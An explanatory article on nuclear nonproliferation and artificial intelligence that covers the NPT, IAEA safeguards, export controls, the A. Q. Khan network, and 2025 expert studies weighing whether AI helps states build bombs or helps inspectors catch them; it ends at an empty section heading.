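# Nuclear nonproliferation and artificial intelligence

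## What does nuclear nonproliferation consist of, and where does AI enter?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states, or non-state groups, from acquiring nuclear weapons. It relies on a treaty that nearly every country has joined, an inspectorate in Vienna, controls on exports of nuclear equipment, promises by nuclear powers to defend their allies, and pressure, up to air strikes, on governments that try to get a bomb anyway. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that together they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

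Nuclear nonproliferation depends on certain tasks staying difficult, such as making bomb material and hiding the plant that makes it. Artificial intelligence matters because it makes many technical tasks easier. It helps inspectors and intelligence services as well as the people they watch, and specialists disagree about which side gains more.

### The steps to a bomb

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material, turn it into a working explosive device, and have a way to carry the device to a target, usually by missile or aircraft. Specialists call the middle step weaponization.

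Fissile material here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons and reactors. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Reactor fuel typically contains 3.5 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium 90 per cent or more. Uranium officially counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent. The two isotopes behave almost identically, so separating them is difficult and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics*, calls enrichment the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel. The United States developed reprocessing for its wartime bomb programme, and scientists found civilian uses later, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.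 Both processes are dual-use, because a country that wants them for its power stations can also use them to make bomb material.

Weaponization is much harder to observe from outside than enrichment. An enrichment plant is a factory with deliveries and waste, whereas weapons design can go on in a building that looks like any other laboratory.

The United States at first tried to control the knowledge of how to build a bomb, but this failed. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that an American intelligence report of 1949 gave 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet weapon, and that the Soviet Union tested one within months. Much poorer countries, including Pakistan and North Korea, have since built their own. Inspectors can still check a stock of uranium by weighing it, even after bomb-making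 instructions have been published and can't be withdrawn. The Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), by a bipartisan American task force, assumes that basic instructions for a crude bomb already circulate widely, and concludes that this makes it all the more essential to guard the ingredients.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans on the assumption that a state lacks only the nuclear material for a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of material, meaning how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already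 built the necessary workshops, tested its processes and finished every non-nuclear component.

That assumption is deliberately pessimistic. A real programme also needs people with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience and that written instructions don't fully convey. A large part of the dispute over AI and nuclear weapons is about how much of the remaining difficulty lies in acquiring tacit knowledge, and how much of that knowledge an AI model could supply.

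### The treaty and its bargain

In the early 1960s most forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread to nearly every country that could build them. President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. The secret study behind that warning named eight candidates for the coming decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six.

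China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, prompted President Lyndon Johnson to appoint a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. The committee considered whether it might be tolerable, or even desirable, for friendly countries to acquire nuclear weapons. It concluded unanimously that the United States should try to prevent their spread in every case. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep nuclear weapons from its allies, and the two rivals "colluded", in the task force's word, to prevent proliferation.

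The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament from the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). Article VI, which contains the disarmament promise, sets no deadline. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined and later announced its withdrawal.

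The bargain is weak on dual-use technology. The right to peaceful nuclear energy leaves room for national enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a state can follow every rule and still come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon. Analysts call this nuclear latency, and Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some degree of it as a hedge.

### Four ways to stop a builder

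The treaty had little force on its own. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, and governments spent the following decades adding other instruments to support it. The Belfer Center task force sorts these instruments by their effect on anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon.

| Aim | What governments try to do | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Dissuade | Make the pursuit of a bomb look costly and risky | IAEA inspections, sanctions, diplomatic pressure, exposure of secret work |
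| Deny | Keep material, equipment and expertise out of reach | Export controls, protection of nuclear material, action against smuggling |
| Incentivize | Reward restraint | Civilian nuclear cooperation, security guarantees, military aid, steps towards disarmament |
| Counter | Disrupt a programme already under way | Interception of shipments, arrests, covert and cyber operations, military strikes |

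Inspectors have no power to stop anyone, but inspections fall under "dissuade" because they create a risk of early discovery, which would give other governments time to act. The IAEA itself describes this deterrent effect as essentially impossible to quantify.

### How the inspectors count

The IAEA calls its inspection system safeguards. A state declares the type, quantity and location of its nuclear material, and the agency independently verifies the declaration. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of them under comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

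Inspectors mainly compare a plant's records with the material that is physically there. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation without opening them, and take small samples for laboratory analysis. The agency also fits tamper-proof seals and installs cameras to preserve what it calls "continuity of knowledge" between visits. Combining these methods makes it harder to hide missing material. An operator who replaced a fuel assembly with a dummy might satisfy someone counting items, but would also have to get past the seal, the camera and the radiation detector. Every year the agency reviews all the information it holds on a state, plans and carries out inspections accordingly, and draws a formal conclusion about whether the state has kept its obligations.

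To decide how closely to look, inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA calls this the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first, it is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235.

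Before Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. About 264 of those kilograms were uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the agency's values, including 8 kilograms for plutonium, allow for losses in manufacture. People often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA schedules its inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. If it halved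 the plutonium value, Moore estimates, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states that already underfund the agency would have to pay for it. The 8-kilogram value therefore reflects what governments will pay for as well as physics, and Moore thinks this arguably leaves a gap in the system.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Bookkeeping can only track material that is in the books. Comprehensive agreements gave the IAEA the right to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared. This approach missed a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War and special United Nations teams then destroyed. Around the same time, the IAEA found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

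The IAEA's response began in 1993 as Programme 93+2. It aimed to let inspectors check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which meant looking for things the state had left out. The agency could take some of the new measures under its existing authority, but others needed new consent from each state, so in 1997 its board adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and certain wastes, and open more locations to inspectors. Where the protocol is in force and the agency finds no sign of hidden material or activity, it can reach its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use.

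The IAEA has so far drawn the broader conclusion for only 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have the protocol in force, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The protocol is voluntary, and a government can later stop applying it. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it until early 2006 and again from January 2016 under a deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025).

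### Suppliers, guarantees and force

In 1974 India detonated what it described as a peaceful nuclear explosive. In response, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, originally called the London Club. That year exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and the group later wrote guidelines for sensitive exports in general. The guidelines are voluntary internationally, but member governments write them into their own law. They did not stop A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, from running a large illicit supply network, and Pakistani technology reached the Iranian, Libyan and North Korean programmes. Denial also includes protecting and removing nuclear material, which has a good record. More than half of the countries that once held separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium have got rid of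 it.

Security guarantees address the reasons a country might want a bomb, which export controls do not. Under extended deterrence, the United States promises to defend its allies, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons, and the allies forgo theirs. The arrangement was always partly a threat, since Washington could withdraw protection from an ally that sought its own weapons, and American officials periodically reminded allies of this. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact more bluntly.

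Force is the last resort, and its results are mixed. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The Syrian strike seems to have ended Syria's effort. The Belfer Center task force judged that the Iraqi strike led Saddam Hussein to redouble his effort and choose methods that were harder to detect. If so, the strike contributed to the hidden programme whose discovery a decade later exposed the weakness of safeguards.

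It is hard to establish how much credit any of this deserves. Only North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons in the last twenty-five years, against forecasts of dozens. But the task force itself accepts that the overwhelming majority of states see no need for them, so their restraint is weak evidence that nonproliferation efforts work. Countries like Sweden and Australia, which seriously considered or pursued a bomb and then gave it up, are more informative. Robichaud suspects that the spread of a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons counted for more than guarantees, controls or threats, though he also thinks these reinforced one another.

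### The system in 2026

Parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia alone had blocked agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the latest failure on several countries, citing the war in Iran and the nuclear powers' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament. The fourth and last draft still covered disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but the long passages on Iran had been cut to a single bracketed paragraph, and delegations could not agree even on that. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes the American delegate wondering whether the review process had lost its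 relevance. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief pointed out the same day that the treaty's legal obligations still apply.

The disarmament half of the bargain looks weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. SIPRI expects the world's total number of warheads to start rising, after falling since the Cold War. In March, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal.

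Iran is a test of the rest of the nonproliferation regime. Israel and the United States began attacking the country again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have had no access to its key nuclear sites since the first strikes in June 2025. Members of its parliament debated leaving the NPT in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later the chairman of the parliament's security commission said that legislators had drafted withdrawal bills and would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave (TASS, *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

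American allies are a less prominent concern. The task force describes discussions in Poland, Germany and South Korea about depending less on the United States, possibly by acquiring their own nuclear weapons, but notes that no public evidence shows any of them has decided to build one. It considers talk of a "cascade", in which one new nuclear state leads to the next, probably overstated, but finds it plausible that three to five more states will seek the bomb within a decade.

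### Where AI enters

AI could affect this system in several ways. It may help someone build a weapon. The Belfer Center task force lists it with computer-aided design and 3D printing among the technologies that have eased some technical and knowledge bottlenecks. It may also help inspectors and intelligence analysts, who have more satellite imagery, sensor readings and public records than they can study. Theft and sabotage are a separate concern, because a group could steal fissile material instead of producing it, or attack a reactor without having a bomb.

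AI companies try to keep their models from helping with nuclear weapons. This brings back the control of knowledge, which nuclear policy had largely given up in favour of controlling material, and gives private firms a job that used to belong to governments.

AI can also affect demand for nuclear technology and weapons. Data centres add to the electricity demand that is reviving interest in nuclear power, which could spread dual-use technology. Military uses of AI may make some governments feel less secure. Delegates at the 2026 review conference first worked from a draft that referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but the reference was gone by the fourth version.

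Finally, people have looked to nuclear policy for ways to govern AI. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Robichaud doubts that the analogy is a good one, because the IAEA's inspectors know which activities are dangerous and how to monitor them, while no comparable agreement exists for AI. He does see computing power as a possible counterpart to fissile material, since the clusters of machines that train the largest models are expensive and can be located. But it is much harder to tell what those machines are being used for.

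## What have task forces and think tanks concluded about AI and the spread of nuclear weapons?

Much of the think-tank work on AI and nuclear weapons concerns arsenals that already exist. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025), for example, divides the subject into the systems that command nuclear forces, the balance between those forces, and AI-enabled conventional weapons that could add to nuclear risks, but does not list the emergence of new nuclear states. Three American groups addressed the spread of nuclear weapons more directly in 2025, when they asked experts how AI might help people who want a bomb or its ingredients, and the people trying to stop them. All three concluded that AI could help both sides, but none tested how much.

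### The task force and its model from 1965

Harvard's Belfer Center, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, convened the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security in October 2024. The heads of the three institutions, Meghan O'Sullivan, Tino Cuéllar and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, chaired it. None of the thirteen other members was an AI researcher, and most had held high office. Stephen Hadley and Susan Rice had been national security advisers, Sam Nunn and Bob Corker had chaired Senate committees, Michael Morell had been acting director of the CIA, and Admiral Sandy Winnefeld had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

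The Belfer Center group met four times, finishing in July 2025, and heard briefings from outside experts. It considered why states might now want a bomb and how more nuclear states would affect the United States, then compared four policies, ranging from fairly permissive towards new nuclear states to strict towards all of them. The group used these policies to help it think through the issue rather than as finished proposals. Some American analysts and former officials had revived the case for permissiveness, arguing that allies with their own weapons would need less protection and could do more against shared adversaries.

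The members rejected that case. An ally's government can change, and an exception for one ally would make the next country harder to stop. An ally that rushed to build a bomb could also provoke the attack it feared. If South Korea tried to build one, North Korea or China might respond with sabotage or military strikes. The group concluded unanimously that Washington should oppose new nuclear arsenals anywhere. Four staff members wrote most of the report, and the members endorsed its general thrust without necessarily agreeing with every finding.

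The group took its method from the Gilpatric Committee of 1964–65, settling broad principles before discussing particular countries. That committee, formally the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, had ten members, including the former CIA director Allen Dulles and two scientists from the American weapons programme, George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York. They disagreed at first, but all ten signed the report they presented to Johnson on 21 January 1965. They recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a complete test ban, a larger budget for the IAEA, and a mix of pressure and rewards for individual countries. India, for instance, might get help with scientific projects that would bring it prestige without bringing it closer to a bomb. They also thought that other countries would not forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely while the United States and the Soviet Union continued their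 arms race, and proposed that both cut their strategic forces by about 30 per cent.

The Belfer Center task force credits these recommendations with establishing current American nonproliferation policy. At the time, McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, warned the president that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about them and that there would be no public discussion of them for the time being, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The White House never formally issued the presidential directive that the committee had drafted to put its advice into effect. *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, nominated the committee's report as the most important American government report on nuclear matters to have received so little notice.

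The committee's forecast was only partly right. It warned that without energetic action the number of countries with weapons programmes would start to rise faster, "possibly beginning within a matter of months". It expected that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would decide to do the same, and then probably Germany. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons, but Japan, Egypt and Germany did not, perhaps because the US government then did much of what the committee had asked for.

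### The task force's view of AI

The Belfer Center group's 2025 report discusses AI only briefly, mainly in a passage on new technologies, a short box and one recommendation. Its recommendations fall under five headings: alliances, diplomacy with China and Russia, the bargains behind the NPT, nuclear exports (where rising electricity demand gives Washington an opening), and the capacity of the American government. AI has no chapter or annex of its own, while a three-page annex covers how to respond if an ally gets the bomb anyway, a question the group left open.

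The task force says that AI, computer-aided design, 3D printing, specialised machine tools and the slow spread of older equipment are wearing down chokepoints, the difficult steps that a weapons programme can't avoid and that few organisations can perform. Export controls work by guarding these steps. The task force explains that a programme with 3D printers could make sensitive parts itself instead of buying them through suppliers that governments watch. AI could speed up the complex modelling that goes into weapons design and reduce the expertise a team needs. The task force concludes that "developing nuclear weapons could become easier, faster, and cheaper".

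That conclusion covers all of these technologies together, so AI may account for most of the change or almost none of it. The task force cites no weapons programme that AI has helped and doesn't estimate how much time or money AI might save. It assumes that instructions for a crude bomb already circulate, so a model that merely repeats them would add little. AI would matter more if it helped produce fissile material or supplied tacit knowledge.

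The task force says that better sensors, language models and the collection of public information could help intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent researchers notice some signs of a weapons programme. AI that combines many sources could also speed up nuclear forensics, which traces nuclear material to its origin. The task force sees a need for help with data already, citing a US Government Accountability Office finding that the volume of data reaching the IAEA from remote monitoring systems tripled between 2016 and 2022. New reactors will add more.

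The task force therefore recommends a government initiative to acquire detection and monitoring tools faster, including AI-enabled ones. It wants to maintain and perhaps expand the existing research programmes of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American warheads and develops nonproliferation technology. It says the work "may warrant a doubling of current funding", but that the national laboratories and universities could not absorb that much at once, so the first money should go into building up their capacity. The three chairs also complain in the report that the administration is cutting budgets and staff at many of the agencies that manage proliferation. The recommendation doesn't cover what AI companies should let their models do.

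Because it expects that bombs may become easier to build, the task force also wants the government to revise sanctions that rest on dated assumptions. American law, for example, imposes its harshest economic penalties when a country sets off a nuclear test explosion. A future nuclear state might never do so, or might demonstrate its ability with a "cold test" that involves no nuclear explosion.

Its best-known estimate, that three to five more states might plausibly seek a bomb within a decade, has little to do with AI. The group gives no method for the estimate, which counts states that seek a weapon, including any that would fail to get one. The reasons it offers are political. Saudi leaders have said they would follow if Iran got the bomb, and leaders in Japan, Türkiye, Poland, Germany and South Korea have discussed alternatives to American protection. Several of these countries have advanced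 industries, so they have presumably held back more by choice than for lack of skill. AI would make a larger difference to a poorer country with fewer engineers.

At a Harvard event in April 2026, several task force members discussed signs that Washington was becoming more open to "allied proliferation", the option they had earlier rejected, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Deterring the next nuclear arms race* (2026). Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor and task force member, saw a serious danger of a new nuclear arms race, though probably a slower one than the last.

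### The FutureSafe interviews

NTI published its own study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), two months after the task force reported. It was the first product of NTI's FutureSafe programme and drew on interviews with 32 people, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory director Kim Budil, former Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Mike Mullen, physicists, arms control scholars, and the writer Cory Doctorow. The team asked six broad questions about how new commercial technology could affect nuclear security, and grouped the most frequent answers into three risks and three opportunities.

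This kind of exercise, often called horizon scanning, collects informed guesses about what might become important, without trying to determine how likely each one is. Shaw and colleagues say the study is not a consensus and does not reflect the views of any single interviewee. They report that "several" or "multiple" people raised a concern, and rarely give a count.

Two of the three risks concern countries that already have nuclear weapons. The first is that nuclear forces are becoming easier to attack, above all through the people who run them. Data from phones, apps and data brokers could help an adversary identify missile crews, then deceive, harass or distract them in large numbers. Shaw and colleagues cite a strike on New Year's Day 2023 that killed 89 Russian soldiers in occupied Ukraine, which Russia blamed on the soldiers' phone use. An adversary could also target a president, who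 might make "good decisions based on bad information". The other risk is that nuclear war could start in new ways, for example if cheap drones or satellites make it possible to hit nuclear forces without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's drone attack on five Russian air bases in June 2025 reportedly struck nuclear-capable bombers.

The remaining risk, proliferation and nuclear terrorism, takes up a single page. Here the interviewees worried most about hidden uranium enrichment. Newer enrichment plants use less energy and are easier to conceal. A bomb also needs far less enrichment work than a year's fuel for a large power reactor, so a secret plant can be small. Several interviewees feared that AI could make tacit and specialised knowledge easier to obtain, help people find new methods, and steer researchers away from dead ends. They added that creating and maintaining a weapons programme would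 still be difficult.

These worries are plausible, but the study didn't investigate them. Shaw and colleagues say at the start that they don't focus on "uplift", the help AI might give less capable groups seeking nuclear weapons, because others already discuss it. Yet making tacit knowledge easier to obtain is a form of uplift. The page on proliferation contains the concerns of well-informed people, but no evidence about whether existing AI models can do any of these things.

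The opportunities are more reliable warning of an attack, nuclear forces that are harder to disable, and better tools for arms control and nonproliferation. For nonproliferation, the study gives figures from a project that NTI ran with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies in 2019 and 2020, which used machine learning to search trade records for companies that might be dealing illicitly in nuclear goods. The software flagged about twice as many possibly high-risk companies as earlier manual work, and in one set of more than four million records it helped to find 50 new leads. Shaw and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 turned out to be real smugglers, so the result shows that software can produce leads quickly, but not how good they are.

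Shaw and colleagues mainly recommend that Congress create a National Security Commission on Nuclear Security Innovation, modelled on an earlier commission on AI. In 2021 that commission urged the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the government's 2022 nuclear strategy included a commitment to keep a human "in the loop". Shaw and colleagues think that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because the human may be acting on false information. They also propose new government units to bring in commercial technology, and argue that the United States is about to spend $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion replacing Cold War weapons without asking whether the old designs still make sense.

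The remedy fits the risks to existing arsenals much better than the risk of new ones. Shaw and colleagues want the commission to look specifically at the human and network weaknesses of nuclear forces, but give it no comparable task on hidden enrichment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has kept that emphasis. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its weapons systems with AI in mind.

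### Guarding the material

The third group, an AI task force, had a much narrower job. The Office of International Nuclear Security, also part of the National Nuclear Security Administration, set it up in 2025 to advise the office on what to do about AI. The office works with other countries to prevent the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear sites. Preventing theft helps limit the spread of weapons because anyone who steals fissile material can skip producing it, which is the hardest step in building a weapon.

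*Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) is based on a questionnaire the task force sent to 15 specialists at four national laboratories (Oak Ridge, Sandia, Savannah River and Idaho) and two discussions it held with them in August 2025. The specialists worked on physical and computer security, transport, insider threats, nuclear engineering and AI. Some answered alone and others sent a joint reply from their laboratory, so the paper reflects fewer than 15 independent opinions.

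The specialists named three main uses for AI: helping guards watch cameras and fences, protecting computer networks at nuclear sites, and spotting employees who might steal or sabotage. One specialist called this insider threat "one of the most severe concerns to nuclear security globally". Several noted that existing methods of detecting it rely mainly on badge records and camera footage and have serious limits, as the sabotage of Belgium's Doel 4 reactor in 2014 showed. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) warns that using AI for this purpose also brings problems, including invasions of privacy and new openings for attackers.

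Only one specialist wanted the office to develop its own AI tools. The rest saw it as a go-between that could explain AI to security staff and explain nuclear security to AI developers. Their six suggested activities, in order of priority, were:

1. methods for testing AI systems in particular uses, such as detecting intruders;
2. realistic scenarios to test them against;
3. exchange of experience between sites that have tried AI;
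4. help for partner countries in writing rules and checking procedures;
5. guidance on how to evaluate products;
6. training.

Testing comes first because a security system can fail by missing an intruder or by raising so many false alarms that guards stop paying attention. One specialist tested commercial video software against staged intrusions and found that comparing products on both kinds of failure took careful work. Baweja and colleagues suggest building a shared testbed where partner countries, regulators and reactor companies could try out AI systems. Baweja and colleagues would judge success by things the office can count, such as fewer false alarms, faster responses and lower costs.

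The specialists disagreed about language models. Some thought they could help summarise documents, write training exercises or search logs and emails for signs of an insider threat. Others worried about invented facts, or about models that a hostile country might have trained, and one wrote, "I see no clear use case for LLMs at this point". Baweja and colleagues finished the paper in September 2025, but Pacific Northwest National Laboratory didn't put it online until 30 May 2026, so its judgments about language models, which date from the summer of 2025, were already old by then.

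### How far to trust the answers

The three exercises produce different kinds of evidence. Deliberation among former officials is a reasonable way to decide whether the United States should tolerate a South Korean bomb, which requires weighing one national interest against another. It is a poor way to find out whether AI shortens a weapons programme, a factual question that senior officials have no special means of answering. Interviews are useful for finding possibilities that a committee might miss, but not for ranking them. The laboratory specialists had the most direct knowledge of their subject, which was guarding buildings and material, but nobody asked them about building a bomb.

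The agreement between the task force and FutureSafe is also weaker evidence than it looks. NTI helped convene the task force and carried out FutureSafe. Moniz and Winnefeld sat on the task force and were interviewed for FutureSafe, and Patricia Jaworek of NTI contributed to both reports. FutureSafe also interviewed one of its donors, the investor Ray Rothrock. None of this is improper, but the two reports are not independent. FutureSafe's list of interviewees includes nobody from a company that builds frontier AI models. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, did bring AI specialists and nuclear security specialists together to discuss how criminals might misuse such models.

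The groups differed most on remedies, partly because they advised different people. The task force wrote for whoever makes American foreign policy over the next ten years, and treated AI as one more reason to strengthen existing alliances and inspections. FutureSafe addressed Congress, asked for new institutions, and wrote about technology with much more urgency. The laboratory specialists advised a single government office, and recommended small pilot projects that it could expand if they worked.

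The groups also differ in how much they trust people and machines. The laboratory specialists wanted AI to advise human decision-makers but not to make the decisions. FutureSafe warns mainly that an adversary can now manipulate those same humans. The two views are compatible, but together they suggest that having a person check the machine's output is a weaker protection than it seems. The task force is more hopeful about language models than some of the laboratory specialists are, perhaps because the consequences of a mistake differ. A false lead about a suspicious company wastes a few hours of an analyst's time, while a false report inside a plant that holds plutonium could send guards to the wrong place.

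Later work has turned towards diplomacy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) draws lessons from the nuclear age for governing AI. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, announces a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that both Beijing and Washington might accept. The task force wants to repair the existing treaties and institutions because it believes nobody could build them from scratch today. Perry World House, by contrast, thinks that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers", and that AI may be one of the few nuclear subjects on which rivals will still make a deal.

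## Does AI make it easier for a state to build a bomb?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that AI makes it easier for a state to build a bomb and will probably help more over time. Allison and Herzog reason that companies write software for a narrow nuclear task only if some industry will pay for it, and often none will. Language models are general-purpose, and their makers earn more by improving them across mathematics, programming and science. A model built for spreadsheets or drug discovery therefore gains some physics that is useful for weapons, and a state that wants a bomb benefits from research that other customers have paid for.

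AI would help mainly by reducing the number of skilled people a state needs. Designing a bomb and hiding the work have always taken skilled staff, who are scarce. Allison and Herzog expect that language models may soon replace some of them, citing, among other sources, a 2025 chapter by Kaplow and Musto, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*. Models trained on open literature and technical manuals might also guide less experienced staff through weaponization, which Allison and Herzog call "compressing" tacit knowledge. In their worst case, the best models rival entire weapons design teams within a few years.

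A programme could save more by combining AI models with other tools. Simulation software can do calculations that once needed large teams, and can replace some tests that outsiders might notice. 3D printing could help a programme get round export controls, as the Belfer Center task force also warned. Together, these tools would make the programme smaller and harder to detect. Allison and Herzog think governments once put off by the complexity of building a bomb may come to see it as feasible.

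Allison and Herzog accept that physics limits how much AI can help. Even with superintelligent design aids, a builder would need material and the means to process it, so in their formal model of the race between concealment and detection, the builder's capability levels off at a ceiling. Their claims about how AI could help below that ceiling are mostly tentative. They write that models "may" guide decisions and "may" reduce barriers, and they have no example of a programme that AI has sped up.

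A 2024 commentary from the European Leadership Network held that AI could let people who lack the knowledge to produce fissile material acquire weapons of mass destruction. That gives knowledge too much weight, since enrichment also requires a factory. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* counts AI as only one of several things that make weapons easier to acquire, like having more physics PhDs, and notes that governments don't regulate advanced degrees the way they regulate weapons. The comparison is only partly fair, because a physicist takes years to train and may emigrate or talk to a foreign intelligence service, while a state can put a downloaded model to work the same day.

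### What happened to Khan's customers

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, expects AI, 3D printing and remote sensing to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages: someone gets access to it (diffusion), puts it to wide use (adoption) and rebuilds existing systems around it (integration), and then other governments act to contain the effects (stabilization). Adoption is hard without tacit knowledge and without what Montgomery calls absorption capacity, which consists of money, an industrial base, and an organisation able to experiment and learn.

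Montgomery's main evidence is the A. Q. Khan network, where diffusion should have been easy. Khan stole plans for a centrifuge design that Urenco, a European enrichment company, had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen one material or tolerance over another. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to follow them. Scott Kemp, whom Montgomery cites, estimates that the resulting machine took six years to develop, compared with an average of two years for countries that worked out simple designs themselves.

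Khan's customers did no better. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Iran knew its centrifuge was poor but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. The shared parts also exposed the customers. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping to Libya, and they tracked the parts from the factory to the ship they intercepted in 2003. North Korea chose a better design and was probably making its own parts by 2009, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not speed it up. Montgomery counts the episode as a success for nonproliferation.

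Khan's customers had drawings but lacked people who understood them. Their experience suggests that a language model won't help much if it is like a better set of drawings. It would supply some of what they were missing if it is more like an engineer who answers questions at any hour and can explain why a designer chose a certain tolerance. The Khan case can't show which comparison is more accurate. Montgomery says little about AI as a help to builders, and most of that part of the essay concerns detection.

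Allison and Herzog reply that AI, unlike the hardware in Montgomery's cases, is everywhere. Most states probably already have people who use it well, much as Ukraine had drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone force. This is a good argument that states could adopt AI easily, but the hobbyists had spent years flying real drones, while someone who is fluent with a chatbot may never have run a centrifuge. Several of Montgomery's other barriers are political or managerial, and better technical advice would not have removed them. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed damagingly with each other, nobody supervised Khan, and Libya may have wanted its programme mainly as a bargaining chip.

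### What specialists expected in 2025

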